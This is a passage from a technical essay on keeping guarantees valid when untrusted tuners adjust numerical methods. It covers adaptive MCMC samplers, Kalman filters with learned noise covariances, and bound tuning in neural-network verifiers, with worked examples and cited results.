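Containment excludes settings that become slower and slower. Suppose the two-state sampler switches with probability $1/(n+1)^2$ at step $n$. The changes shrink to zero and ignore the state, and every kernel is correct. But the probability that the walk never switches is

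$$\left(1-\tfrac14\right)\left(1-\tfrac19\right)\left(1-\tfrac1{16}\right)\cdots = \tfrac12,$$

so half of all runs never leave their starting state. Clipping $\theta$ to the range from 0.1 to 0.9 restores containment, since every permitted setting then comes within 0.01 of the target in at most 18 steps. Clipping does not provide diminishing adaptation, however, and Liang's tuner stays within that range.

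Containment also excludes walks that drift further and further away. Roberts and Rosenthal describe an infinite staircase on which two correct kernels, combined by a particular rule, make the walk climb forever. As in the two-gain example, each kernel has its own drift function, but no shared one exists. A drift function is the random counterpart of a Lyapunov function, and it falls on average when the walk is far from the centre. Containment holds if a single drift function works for every permitted setting and the walk also meets a condition on how it mixes near the centre. Bai, Roberts and Rosenthal (2010) derive further sufficient conditions in *On the Containment Condition for Adaptive Markov Chain Monte Carlo Algorithms*.

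If containment fails, the sampler may still converge. But Green and colleagues cite a result by Łatuszyński and Rosenthal that, without containment, the sampler has a positive probability of becoming less efficient than any sampler with a fixed setting.

### Why the changes can go on forever

The proof is easiest when there is one number of steps $N$ that brings the sampler within $\varepsilon$ of the target from every state, under any permitted setting held fixed. The proof starts at a point in the run after which the kernel is very unlikely to change by more than $\varepsilon/N^2$ in any of the next $N$ steps. It then compares the sampler over those steps with a copy whose setting stays fixed. If no larger change occurs, the two kernels stay within $\varepsilon/N$ of each other, so the sampler and the copy can be made to agree at each step except with probability $\varepsilon/N$, or $\varepsilon$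 in total. The copy ends within $\varepsilon$ of the target. Allowing another $\varepsilon$ for the chance of a larger change, the sampler ends within $3\varepsilon$ of the target.

The slow-variation theorem for scheduled controllers uses a similar comparison with a frozen system. For the sampler, only changes within the last $N$ steps matter, because the effects of earlier ones die out. Changes of size $1/n$ have an infinite sum, so the setting may move back and forth across the permitted range forever, taking longer each time. The solver theorem needed changes with a finite sum because it had no guaranteed rate at which earlier effects die out.

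A constant rate limit gives an approximate answer. If $\theta$ stays between 0.1 and 0.9 and changes by at most 0.0001 per step, the same comparison shows that the walk spends between 47.5% and 52.5% of its time in the first state in the long run. This holds even if the tuner sees the state.

If an interface makes changes rarer instead of smaller, a faulty tuner can still distort the running average. Roberts and Rosenthal divide a run into blocks, each far longer than all the earlier ones together. In block $k$, the tuner follows the faulty rule for the reach with probability $1/k$ and otherwise keeps the setting fixed. A change is unlikely at any given late step, so both conditions hold. But faulty blocks keep recurring, and each one dominates the running average by the time it ends. A limit on the size of every change prevents this if the limit shrinks as the run continues.

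### Reinforcement learning chooses the proposals

In *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive MCMC*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a neural network to choose the centre of each proposal based on the current state. This dependence on the current state caused the error in Liang's example. They avoid the error by including the network's choice at both ends of the move in the acceptance probability.

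In the first state of the two-state sampler, the tuner proposes a switch with probability 0.1, and the sampler always accepts because the reverse move is nine times as likely to be proposed. In the second state, the tuner proposes a switch with probability 0.9, and the sampler accepts one in nine of these proposals. The walk therefore switches with probability 0.1 from either state and spends half its time in each. This correction requires trusted software to evaluate the same network at both the current state and the candidate, so a tuner that only outputs a setting for the current state doesn't provide enough information.

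With the correction, any suitable fixed network samples from the right target. Training is the remaining danger, because it changes the network's weights $w$ in response to the walk. The reward for each step grows with the length of the proposed move and the probability of accepting it, and the update is

$$w_{n+1} = w_n + \eta_n g_n, \qquad |g_n| \le \tau, \qquad \sum_n \eta_n < \infty.$$

Here $g_n$ is the estimated direction of improvement, clipped to length $\tau$, and $\eta_n$ is the learning rate. Each update moves the weights by at most $\eta_n\tau$. This bound shrinks to zero, which gives diminishing adaptation. Over the whole run, the weights move by at most $\tau$ times the sum of the learning rates. That sum is finite, so the weights stay in a bounded region, away from extreme values. Diminishing adaptation alone does not require a finite sum.

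Containment also depends on the form of the proposal. Wang and colleagues use a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, and keep its centre within a bounded distance of the current state. The probabilities of proposing a move and its reverse then differ by at most a constant factor. For targets whose tails fall faster than exponentially and meet a condition on their shape, a single drift function then works for all weights in the region.

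The theorem holds for any method of estimating $g_n$, so a hostile update cannot prevent eventual convergence if trusted software enforces the clipping, the learning rates and the form of the network. The two conditions alone do not bound how long convergence takes. *Upper and lower bounds on the subgeometric convergence of adaptive Markov chain* (2024) derives explicit rates for slowly converging samplers whose adaptation diminishes fast enough.

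Wang and colleagues tested the method on 44 problems from PosteriorDB, a public collection of statistical models with reference samples. They compared it with a widely used adaptive random walk. Neither method uses the gradient of the target. The learned sampler made larger moves on 86% of the problems, and its samples matched the reference better on 93%. In a separate test, the target had two well-separated peaks. The network learned to jump between them, while two standard gradient-based samplers had difficulty leaving the peak where they started.

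The method did worse on the largest problems. With 66 unknowns, it ended up with a network whose proposals the sampler always rejected. A sampler that does not move for thousands of steps can still satisfy a theorem about eventual convergence. The successes are also weak evidence for the theorem, because Wang and colleagues froze the network before drawing the 5,000 samples they scored, and the fixed-setting guarantee already covers those samples.

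### Easier conditions, or no adaptation at all

Containment is hard to verify because it concerns the convergence times of kernels that nobody can calculate. Chotard (2026), in *Ergodicity of an Adaptive MCMC Sampler under a Probability Bound*, replaces the two conditions with simpler ones on the states and settings themselves:

- For any small probability $\delta$, some closed and bounded region contains both the state and the setting with probability at least $1-\delta$ at every step. For settings with natural boundaries, such as a width that must be positive, the region must also stay away from those boundaries.
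- The distance between successive settings goes to zero in probability.

These conditions are sufficient if the sampler converges at every fixed setting and the proposal varies continuously with the state and the setting. Chotard applies them to Adaptive Metropolis, which shapes its proposals according to the spread of all earlier samples. The first condition holds if the average squared size of the samples stays bounded. The second holds because a new sample changes an average over $n$ earlier ones by only about $1/n$.

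Proving that the samples stay bounded remains difficult. Earlier proofs often assumed a fixed boundary for the states and settings. Chotard objects that a proof is misleading if it relies on a boundary the sampler never reaches in practice. An untrusted tuner may move the settings straight to their limit, so the limit does restrict it in practice. The engineer therefore has to choose a permitted set whose slowest setting is still acceptable.

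*Adaptation of the Independent Metropolis-Hastings Sampler with Normalizing Flow Proposals* (Brofos, Gabrié and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to limit how slow a sampler can be when its proposals come from a neural network and do not depend on the current state. Mixing the network's proposals with those from a fixed distribution can secure containment. Suppose the target's density is nowhere more than five times that of the fixed distribution, and a tenth of the proposals come from the fixed distribution. Then, while the network's parameters are held constant, each step reduces the distance to the target by at least 2%, however bad the network is, so 228 steps bring it within 0.01. The changes in the network must still diminish over time.

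The simplest protection is to let the tuner adapt during a warm-up, discard those samples, and freeze the setting for the rest of the run. Roberts and Rosenthal note that tuning in trial runs before a final run with fixed parameters is common practice. They prove that this method always converges if the sampler converges under every permitted setting. The tuner may do anything during the warm-up, including reacting to the sampler's state. However, it can leave the sampler in an improbable region with a very slow setting, so the final run must be long enough to recover.

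### Errors without a residual

A sampler's output has no check equivalent to a solver's residual, because any single value with positive probability is legitimate. In Liang's example, a user who knows that both states have probability one half would notice the error immediately. But users run samplers to learn these probabilities, and in a space with many dimensions the walk may never visit some important regions.

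The usual diagnostics check whether successive samples are nearly independent and whether separate runs agree. Liang's faulty sampler passes both tests. Whichever state it is in, its next state is the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, so successive samples are independent, and all long runs agree on the wrong answer. The correct sampler with $\theta = 0.1$ looks much worse because its successive states have a correlation of 0.8, so 9,000 steps give an estimate only about as precise as 1,000 independent draws. A tuner rewarded for good diagnostics would select the faulty sampler.

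Even correct samplers can be hard to judge. *Weak convergence of adaptive Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2024) states that poor tuning can make both the estimates and the diagnostics unreliable. Green and colleagues write that estimating a sampler's speed of convergence from its output is often harder than the original problem.

A user can check the samples more directly by comparing them with samples from a trusted source. Brofos and colleagues did this along 10,000 random directions for test problems where exact samples were available. For a physical system without exact samples, they relied on domain knowledge, including a symmetry that makes its two main groups of states equally probable. They also found that adaptation can make samples worse in a run of limited length. On a new problem, the trusted source would usually have to be a second sampler with fixed settings. If that sampler were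 fast enough for a reliable comparison, the user would have little need for the tuner.

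## Kalman filters with learned noise levels

A Kalman filter combines noisy measurements into a running estimate of a quantity such as a vehicle's position. Unlike a sampler, it also outputs a variance, which is the average squared error that the estimate should have. This variance is the filter's certificate. The filter computes it from its settings, so a tuner that changes the settings also changes the certificate.

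### How the filter computes its own error

Suppose a quantity $x$ moves by a random step $w$ every second, and a sensor measures it with a random error $v$:

$$x_k = x_{k-1} + w_k, \qquad y_k = x_k + v_k.$$

The filter has two settings. $Q$ states the variance of the motion steps and $R$ the variance of the sensor errors. At each step the filter updates its estimate $\hat x$ and its reported variance $P$:

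$$M_k = P_{k-1} + Q, \qquad K_k = \frac{M_k}{M_k + R},$$

$$\hat x_k = \hat x_{k-1} + K_k\,(y_k - \hat x_{k-1}), \qquad P_k = (1-K_k)\,M_k.$$

$M$ is the variance before the new measurement arrives. The gain $K$ determines how far the estimate moves towards the measurement. It approaches 1 as $Q$ grows or $R$ shrinks, so the filter relies more on the sensor and less on its previous estimate. For systems with several states, $P$, $Q$ and $R$ are covariance matrices, which also describe how errors in different quantities are related.

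*Recursive KalmanNet* (Mortada, Falcon and colleagues, 2025) summarises the standard guarantee. If the model is linear, the noise is Gaussian and independent over time, and $Q$ and $R$ are the true variances, no estimator has a smaller mean squared error than the Kalman filter. The variance the filter reports is also the true variance of its error.

*A Guided Tour of the Equations of Nonlinear Filtering for Diffusion Processes* (2026) points out that the reported variance depends only on the system's parameters and the starting variance, not on the measurements. With fixed settings, a filter whose estimate is a kilometre off therefore reports the same variance as one whose estimate is exactly right.

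Engineers rarely know $Q$ and $R$. *Unscented KalmanNet* (Ko and Shafieezadeh, 2026) explains that engineers usually fix both in advance, although the real noise changes over time. Other software uses the reported variance to match measurements to objects, weight one sensor against another and make decisions under risk, so a variance that is too small can do harm even when the estimate is good.

### A filter that understates its error

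Let the true variances of the motion and the sensor both be 1, and suppose the tuner sets $Q = 0.01$ and leaves $R$ at 1. When $R = 1$, the update formulas give $P = K$. In the long run $P$ stops changing, so $P = (P+Q)/(P+Q+1)$, or

$$P^2 + QP - Q = 0.$$

For $Q = 0.01$ the positive solution is 0.095. This is both the gain and the reported variance.

The true variance follows from the error $e = x - \hat x$. Substituting the plant into the filter gives

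$$e_k = (1-K)(e_{k-1} + w_k) - K v_k.$$

The three random terms are independent, so their variances add. In the long run the true error variance $T$ satisfies

$$T = (1-K)^2(T+1) + K^2,$$

which gives $T = 4.57$ for $K = 0.095$. *Quantification of mismatch error in randomly switching linear state-space models* (2020) uses the same kind of recursion to derive the true error of a general linear filter with the wrong $Q$ or the wrong model of the motion.

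An engineer who takes three reported standard deviations on each side of the estimate expects that band to contain the true value 99.7% of the time. Here the band extends only $3\sqrt{0.095} = 0.93$ on each side, while the true standard deviation is $\sqrt{4.57} = 2.14$. The band therefore extends 0.43 true standard deviations each way and contains the true value 33% of the time. The estimate is also worse than the raw measurement, whose variance is 1.

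Other settings give the following results in the long run:

| $Q$ | $R$ | Gain | Reported variance | True variance | Truth inside the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 99.7% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 4.57 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 0.98 | 24% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.095 | 9.51 | 4.57 | over 99.9% |

The filters in the second and fourth rows produce identical estimates, because the gain depends only on the ratio of $Q$ to $R$. Their reported variances differ by a factor of 100.

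At $Q = 0$ the filter averages all its measurements equally, and the true error grows without bound. After 100 measurements, the filter reports a variance of 0.01 when the true variance is about 33. In *Performance Analysis of Distributed Filtering under Mismatched Noise Covariances*, Lyu, Wen and colleagues (2024) cite an early result by Fitzgerald that mismatched filters can diverge like this. They prove that for networks of sensors that can jointly observe the whole state, the true error covariance converges under the conditions that guarantee the reported one does, though the two may converge to different values.

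### A guarantee in one direction

If the settings are never below the true variances $Q^\star$ and $R^\star$, and the starting value of $P$ is not below the true starting variance, then the reported variance may be too high, but it is never below the true variance.

The proof compares two recursions. For the Kalman gain, the update of $P$ has an equivalent form that control engineers call Joseph's formula:

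$$P_k = (1-K_k)^2(P_{k-1} + Q_k) + K_k^2 R_k.$$

The true variance follows the same recursion with the true noise:

$$T_k = (1-K_k)^2(T_{k-1} + Q^\star) + K_k^2 R^\star.$$

Both formulas use the same gain, though it may be a poor one. If $T_{k-1} \le P_{k-1}$, every term in the second formula is at most the matching term in the first, so $T_k \le P_k$. By induction, $T_k \le P_k$ at every step. The same argument works for matrices, where the bound holds for the error in every direction.

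The settings may change at every step, so this is an any-sequence guarantee for settings chosen in advance. An interface can enforce it by requiring $Q$ and $R$ to be at least the largest true variances the designer considers possible. If both minimums are 1, the tuner in the example can no longer choose $Q = 0.01$. It can still make the estimate just as bad by choosing $R = 100$, but the filter then reports a variance of 9.51 instead of 0.095. A maximum on $R$ limits how much less useful the certificate can become, because the reported variance in this example never exceeds $R$.

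A floor that is too low by a known factor is also useful. Multiplying $Q$, $R$ and the starting variance by 10 leaves every gain unchanged and multiplies every reported variance by 10. So if the tuner can understate the true variances by at most a factor of 10, trusted software can restore the bound by multiplying the reported variance by 10.

The proof assumes that the filter's model of the motion is correct. In one of Ko and Shafieezadeh's simulations, of a chaotic system called the Lorenz attractor, the conventional filter had the exact noise covariances but slightly wrong coefficients for the motion, and it was strongly overconfident. A floor at the true noise level does not cover errors of this kind, so the designer has to raise it further. A modelling error that persists from step to step also does not behave like independent noise.

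### When the tuner reads the measurements

The induction assumes that the gains are fixed numbers. If a tuner sets them using the measurements, they depend on the same noise that causes the error, and the variances of the three error terms no longer simply add. As with adaptive samplers, a proof for settings chosen in advance may not hold when a rule links the setting to the outcome.

A common-sense tuning rule can break the bound. Suppose the filter has been running with both settings at their true value of 1. The innovation (the difference between the measurement and the prediction) then has a standard deviation of 1.62. The tuner changes nothing unless an innovation exceeds two standard deviations, in which case it treats the measurement as an outlier and raises $R$ so far that the filter ignores it.

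This example has no outliers, and a large innovation often means that $x$ has really moved. When the filter ignores such a measurement, it reports a variance of 1.6, but the average squared error is 6.4. Averaged over all outcomes of one step under this rule, the filter reports a variance of 0.66 while the true mean squared error is 0.88, even though neither noise setting was ever below its true value.

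The bound can still fail when the current measurement is hidden from the tuner. Suppose the tuner makes the filter ignore one measurement but reads that measurement itself. If the innovation was larger than one standard deviation, the tuner makes the filter ignore the next measurement too. Otherwise it raises $Q$ so far that the filter replaces its estimate with the next measurement. After the second step, the filter reports an average variance of 1.5, while the true mean squared error is 2.0. This happens because the filter keeps its old estimate when the innovation indicates a large error, and replaces it only when the innovation indicates that the reported variance is too cautious.

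A filter's settings can safely depend on past measurements if they are correct. *Bayesian Filters via the Stochastic Category* (2026) treats systems whose coefficients depend on past measurements and shows that the Kalman recursion still gives the exact distribution of the state. That result requires the filter to use the system's true covariances, which an untrusted tuner may not supply.

Majda and Tong (2016), in *Rigorous accuracy and robustness analysis for two-scale reduced random Kalman filters*, study simplified filters for very large systems, such as weather models. They prove the one-sided bound when the noise is independent of the coefficients. When it is not, they note that the gain may be correlated with the error, and they instead prove a weaker bound on the normalised error. For a single state, the normalised error is $e^2/P$, which averages 1 if the reported variance $P$ is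 right.

Their remedy is to inflate the reported variance, multiplying it by a factor $r > 1$ at every step. For a filter without the simplifications, their theorem implies that the average normalised error eventually falls to at most $2/(1-1/r)$ per state, or 3 when $r = 3$. The theorem assumes that the filter uses the true noise levels and that the settings are fixed before the current measurement arrives.

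For the scalar filter, a short calculation removes both assumptions if floors keep the settings at or above the true variances. Let $C$ be the inflated variance that the filter carries from one step to the next, so $C_k = rP_k$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\frac{e_k^2}{P_k} \le \frac{e_{k-1}^2}{C_{k-1}} + \frac{w_k^2}{Q_k} + \frac{v_k^2}{R_k}.$$

This holds for every possible outcome of the noise, so it doesn't matter what the tuner has seen. With the floors in place, each of the last two terms averages at most 1. Dividing by $r$ gives

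$$a_k \le \frac{a_{k-1} + 2}{r},$$

where $a_k$ is the average of $e_k^2/C_k$. In the long run $a_k$ is therefore at most $2/(r-1)$.

With $r = 3$ the average normalised error is at most 1, even for a tuner that reads the current measurement, so the probability that the error exceeds three reported standard deviations is at most one in nine. This bound is much weaker than the usual 0.3%, but it holds for every tuner. With both settings held at 1, inflation raises the reported variance from 0.62 to 2.30 and the true variance only from 0.62 to 0.68. But if the tuner makes the filter ignore the sensor for a long time, the reported variance roughly triples at every step and soon becomes too large to be useful. A ceiling on $R$ also prevents this.

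### Testing whether the reported variance is right

Engineers test a filter's consistency by comparing its reported variances with its actual errors. Ko and Shafieezadeh define the two usual measures:

$$\text{NEES} = e^{\mathsf T}P^{-1}e, \qquad \text{NIS} = \nu^{\mathsf T}S^{-1}\nu.$$

NEES, the normalised estimation error squared, requires the true state, so it is mainly a laboratory test. NIS, the normalised innovation squared, requires only the innovation $\nu$ and its reported covariance $S$, so software can compute it during operation. For a consistent filter, the average NEES equals the number of states, and the average NIS equals the number of measured quantities. Higher averages indicate that the filter is overconfident.

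In the example with $Q = 0.01$, NEES and NIS should both average 1. NEES instead averages $4.57/0.095 = 48$. The innovation has a true variance of 6.57 but a reported variance of 1.11, so NIS averages $6.57/1.11 = 5.9$. A monitor tracking NIS would soon detect the problem without knowing the true state.

A tuner can also pass the NIS test with a bad filter. Multiplying both settings by 5.94 gives $Q = 0.059$ and $R = 5.94$. The gain stays at 0.095 and NIS averages exactly 1, but the filter reports a variance of 0.57 when the true variance is still 4.57. The true state is within three reported standard deviations of the estimate 71% of the time. Testing whether innovations are correlated over time would catch this filter, because its successive innovations have a correlation of 0.75 and a correct filter's are uncorrelated. Requiring $Q$ to be at least 1 would have ruled out these settings.

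### Neural networks that set Q and R

Learned noise settings are used mainly in navigation, because the quality of satellite positions and motion sensors varies with the surroundings. *A Hybrid Neural-Assisted Unscented Kalman Filter for Unmanned Ground Vehicle Navigation* (2026) describes two networks that estimate noise levels from one-second windows of sensor readings, one for $Q$ and one for $R$. Their estimates feed an unscented Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear systems by passing a small set of sample states through the model. The networks were trained only on simulated journeys. On 160 minutes of real recordings from two robots and a car, the method reduced position error by an average of 22.7% compared with fixed settings and 12.7% compared with a conventional adaptive rule.

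The results cover only position error, so they don't show whether the reported covariance was right. The filter averages the networks' covariances with fixed ones, giving the fixed values a weight of 50% for $Q$ and 30% for $R$. This creates a floor, though it isn't presented as one, because the settings cannot fall below those shares of the fixed values whatever the networks output. For this floor to guarantee the one-sided bound, the fixed $Q$ would have to be at least twice the true $Q$, and the fixed $R$ at least 3.3 times the true $R$.

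Diker and Klein (2026), in *Neural Aided Adaptive Innovation-Based Invariant Kalman Filter*, apply a similar idea to underwater vehicles. They average a network's estimate of $Q$ with a second estimate calculated from recent innovations. In the scalar case, the second estimate is the mean of $(K\nu)^2$, and it can correct a bad setting. If the scalar filter runs for a long time at $Q = 0.01$, this rule returns 0.059. Repeating this gives 0.17, then 0.34, and eventually the true value of 1. If $Q$ starts at zero, it never recovers, because a filter with no gain makes no corrections from which to estimate $Q$. Diker and Klein report a lower position error than existing methods on data from 80 minutes of real missions. They also say the combination preserves the filter's stability, but the one-sided bound does not cover an estimate of $Q$ based on innovations, because that estimate depends on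 the filter's own errors.

Ko and Shafieezadeh test consistency most thoroughly. Their network multiplies baseline values of $Q$ and $R$, and a clip keeps the multiplier for each variance between 0.1 and 50. The network chooses $R$ after reading the current measurement and its innovation, as the outlier rule above does. Another network adds a bounded correction to the gain. They tested the result on 11 real drone flights, each time training on the other ten:

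| Filter | Position error (m) | Velocity error (m/s) | True state inside the 95% region |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKF, fixed settings | 0.549 | 0.408 | 2.8% |
| KalmanNet | 0.509 | 0.297 | no covariance |
| Bayesian KalmanNet | 0.476 | 0.285 | 53.9% |
| Unscented KalmanNet | 0.426 | 0.268 | 91.2% |

This is good evidence that a trained network can make the reported covariance much more accurate. It is weaker evidence that the covariance has to change over time, because the conventional filter used fixed nominal values and the comparison did not include a filter with larger fixed values. Even the best filter was somewhat overconfident, with a NEES 1.8 times the ideal value.

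Ko and Shafieezadeh acknowledge that their covariance formula is an approximation that ignores the dependence between the gain and the current innovation. They do not prove stability or bound the error. An untrusted tuner could set both multipliers to 0.1, and even with correct baselines the reported variance would be a tenth of the true variance.

### Networks that set the gain directly

KalmanNet (Revach and colleagues, 2022) goes further and computes the gain with a recurrent neural network. The filter needs neither $Q$ nor $R$, but it reports no covariance, so it has no certificate that could be invalidated. Its accuracy depends heavily on the data. *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier evaluation on car radar data in which KalmanNet was less accurate than a conventional filter and its tracking was unstable.

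Such a network can fail by learning to follow its sensor too closely, as KalmanNet did in a radar simulation by Ko and Shafieezadeh. One in ten radar returns had a large spurious error. On the clean returns, KalmanNet's position error was 53 metres, compared with 90 for the conventional filter. On the spurious returns, it was 355 metres, almost exactly the error of the raw radar, while the conventional filter's was 115.

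Later versions restore the covariance. Mortada and colleagues use one network for the gain and another for the part of the covariance that depends on the noise, and combine them with Joseph's formula, which is valid for any gain chosen independently of the noise. They tested their filter on a simulated object moving along a line. The system has two states, so the normalised error should average 2 if the covariance is accurate. Across five noise levels, the average was between 1.9 and 2.2 for their filter and between 3.2 and 27 for an earlier design, Cholesky KalmanNet. They attribute the difference to the earlier design's training objective, which gave the covariance a weight of only 5%. A conventional filter with the correct average sensor variance also averaged 2.0 at every noise level, although its estimates were less accurate at most of them.

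Mortada and colleagues show that their training objective is optimal when the reported covariance matches the actual errors. A trained network may not reach that optimum, and they do not prove that the filter is stable. A follow-up by Falcon, Mortada and colleagues (2025), also titled *Recursive KalmanNet*, tested networks trained only on constant sensor noise levels. In the tests, the noise's standard deviation jumped fivefold halfway through each run. Shortly before the jump, the networks' normalised errors were 1.4 and 3.2 instead of the ideal 2, and five steps after it they were 3.3 and 2.8. Falcon and colleagues conclude that accuracy stays high but the covariances become unreliable. Just after the jump, however, the mean squared error was about 2.4 times that of a network trained on such jumps.

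Mehrfard and colleagues adapted KalmanNet for use in cars, with separate parts for radar, lidar and camera, and made it adjust to the type of object it tracks. On nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, its average error was 2.13 metres along one axis and 0.73 along the other, compared with 4.35 and 1.95 for an unscented Kalman filter (UKF) designed for tracking vehicles. They had not tuned the UKF intensively for the data, so the gap may overstate the benefit. A region that should contain 90% of the normalised position errors contained 60% for the learned filter and 37% for the UKF. The learned covariance was therefore better than the UKF's but still far from reliable.

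The scalar inflation bound also holds when a network sets the gain $K$, because the Cauchy–Schwarz step works for any $K$ if the filter computes the covariance $P$ with Joseph's formula. Trusted software would have to compute $P$ itself, with floors on $Q$ and $R$, instead of accepting a covariance from a second network. The network that sets $K$ could then worsen the estimate, but the reported variance would grow with the error.

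## Bounds that hold for every permitted setting

The Kalman filter's reported variance became trustworthy only after trusted software added floors and inflation. Some components need no such repair, because every permitted setting leads to a true statement about the problem. A poor setting only makes the statement less useful or delays it.

### Slopes in neural-network verifiers

A neural-network verifier tries to prove that a network has some property for every input in a given range, for example that a controller's output never falls below a limit. The network's nonlinear units make this difficult. The most common one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs its input $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise.

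Verifiers in the CROWN family bound the output of each ReLU unit, $\max(z, 0)$, between two straight lines. For an input $z$ between −2 and 1, the upper line joins the unit's outputs at the two ends. The lower line is $\alpha z$, where the slope $\alpha$ is the setting. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower bound, because $\alpha z$ is at most $z$ when $z$ is positive and at most zero when $z$ is negative. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the line is at −0.6 when $z = -2$ and at 0.3 when $z = 1$, below the unit's outputs of 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 1.2$, the line reaches 1.2 at $z = 1$, above the unit's output of 1, so it is not a lower bound.

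*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the verifier combines these lines, working back from the output to the inputs. At each unit, the verifier substitutes the lower line if the unit's output has a positive weight and the upper line if the weight is negative. The result is a linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the network's output. Its minimum over a box of inputs is easy to find, because each input can be set to whichever end of its range gives the lower value.

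Two tiny networks show the effect of the slope. Their input $x$ lies between −2 and 1, and the verifier replaces ReLU$(x)$ with $\alpha x$:

| Slope $\alpha$ | Lower bound on ReLU$(x) - 0.5x$ | Lower bound on ReLU$(x) - 1.2x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.7 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| 1.2 (not permitted) | −1.4 | 0 |
| True minimum | 0 | −0.2 |

The first network needs a slope of 0.5 and the second a slope of 1. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a common default that sets the slope to 0 or 1, depending on which side of zero the interval extends further. Here it sets the slope to 0, which is not the best slope for either network.

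With a slope of 1.2, the verifier would "prove" that the second network's output is never negative, although it is −0.2 at $x = 1$. A tuner rewarded for high bounds would favour this slope. If trusted software clips the slope to between 0 and 1, the same reward is harmless, because any higher bound the tuner finds is still true. The random samplers lacked this protection, so a faulty sampler could score better than a correct one.

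The tuner may also change the slopes at any time and choose a different one for each unit. These changes cannot undo a proved bound, because the network being verified stays the same, whereas in the two-gain example the progress made under one gain could be lost under the other. Once some choice of slopes has proved that the output is at least −0.2, that remains true whatever the tuner does next, and the verifier can keep the best bound found so far. The fixed-setting guarantee is therefore also an any-sequence guarantee.

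### What tuned slopes gain

Xu and colleagues tuned the slopes by gradient descent and clipped them after every step. They compared the resulting bounds with those from linear programming, a slower method that was standard at the time. With untuned slopes, their bound was much looser than the linear program's, but it became tighter within 200 iterations.

This is surprising, because the slopes correspond to variables of that same linear program, so tuning them should at best match it. It happens because the verifier uses the same method to calculate the interval it needs for each unit, such as −2 to 1, so better slopes in early layers give narrower intervals in later ones. The linear program kept its original intervals. When Xu and colleagues rebuilt it with the narrower ones, it again did slightly better than the tuned slopes.

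If the bound is still too loose, the verifier splits the problem in two. In one half it assumes that a chosen unit's input is negative, and in the other that it is not, so the unit is linear in each half. A learned model can choose which unit to split, and this is also safe, because the two halves together cover every case. On the deepest of three image classifiers, Xu and colleagues report these results, with a limit of one hour per property:

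| Method | Average time | Properties that timed out |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, hand-written rule for splitting | 2,855 s | 54.0% |
| Linear programming, neural network chooses the split | 1,871 s | 18.4% |
| Tuned slopes, hand-written rule for splitting | 82 s | 1.6% |

The last row also reflects the gain from processing hundreds of subproblems at once on a graphics processor, so it overstates the effect of the slopes.

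*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) reports that each step of tuning the slopes requires a full backward pass through the network. Xu and colleagues prove that the method can remain undecided even after splitting every unit, because it ignores contradictions between the splits. They add occasional linear programs to detect these contradictions.

Verifiers with tuned slopes remain among the strongest. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks α,β-CROWN, the successor to Xu and colleagues' tool, first of seven tools, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The competition also covered certificates for controllers, with one set of problems that required proving a Lyapunov function valid for a drone model with a neural controller.

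### Correcting a bad slope

For a ReLU, clipping is enough. The permitted slopes for other units, such as the smooth ones in language models, are harder to describe. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, accept any slope $m$ and shift the line until it is valid. For a lower line over the interval from $l$ to $u$, the offset is

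$$b(m) = \min_{l \le z \le u}\bigl(f(z) - mz\bigr),$$

where $f$ is the unit. For the ReLU between −2 and 1, a slope of 1.2 gives an offset of −0.2. The line $1.2z - 0.2$ just touches the unit at $z = 1$ and stays below it elsewhere. With this line, the bound for the second tiny network is −0.2, its true minimum.

If the minimum has no formula, Kern and colleagues enclose the unit between chains of straight segments and calculate the offset from the chains. They build the chains only once, so trying another slope takes little computation. The method proved up to 7.8 times as many properties as existing tools. For a shared set of units, it needs 154 lines of trusted code, compared with 1,340 in α-CROWN.

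### Multipliers and weak duality

The slopes are an example of a more general principle from optimisation called weak duality. Consider the problem of minimising $x$ subject to $x \ge 3$ and $x \ge 0$. The answer is obviously 3, but suppose a solver wants to prove a lower bound without finding it. It picks a multiplier $y \ge 0$ for the constraint $x \ge 3$. For every permitted $x$, the product $y(x-3)$ is at least zero, so subtracting it cannot increase the objective:

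$$x \;\ge\; x - y(x-3) \;=\; 3y + (1-y)x \;\ge\; 3y.$$

The last step requires $y \le 1$, because otherwise $(1-y)x$ would be negative for every $x > 0$. A multiplier of 0.2 proves that the minimum is at least 0.6, and a multiplier of 1 proves that it is at least 3. A multiplier of 1.4 is infeasible, meaning it violates this condition, and the formula would wrongly give 4.2. As with the slopes, an unrestricted tuner rewarded for high bounds would choose an invalid setting.

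With thousands of constraints, the conditions link many multipliers, so clipping each multiplier separately is not enough. Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, trained one network to classify images and a second to output the multipliers that bound the first one's worst error. They chose a formulation that puts no conditions on the multipliers, noting that a network's output is only approximate and so could not be relied on to satisfy conditions exactly.

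A later technique, completion, removes this obstacle. The network predicts some of the multipliers, and a formula calculates the rest so that all the conditions hold. Suppose the example also has the limit $x \le 10$. If $y$ exceeds 1, the term $(1-y)x$ is negative, but never below $10(1-y)$. The valid bound is therefore

$$3y - 10\max(0,\, y-1),$$

which gives 0.2 for $y = 1.4$. *Dual Lagrangian Learning for Conic Optimization* (2024) proves that such a completion always gives a valid bound, and the strongest one possible for the predicted multipliers. The prediction itself must still satisfy simple conditions such as $y \ge 0$, which clipping can enforce.

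### Predicted prices for a power grid

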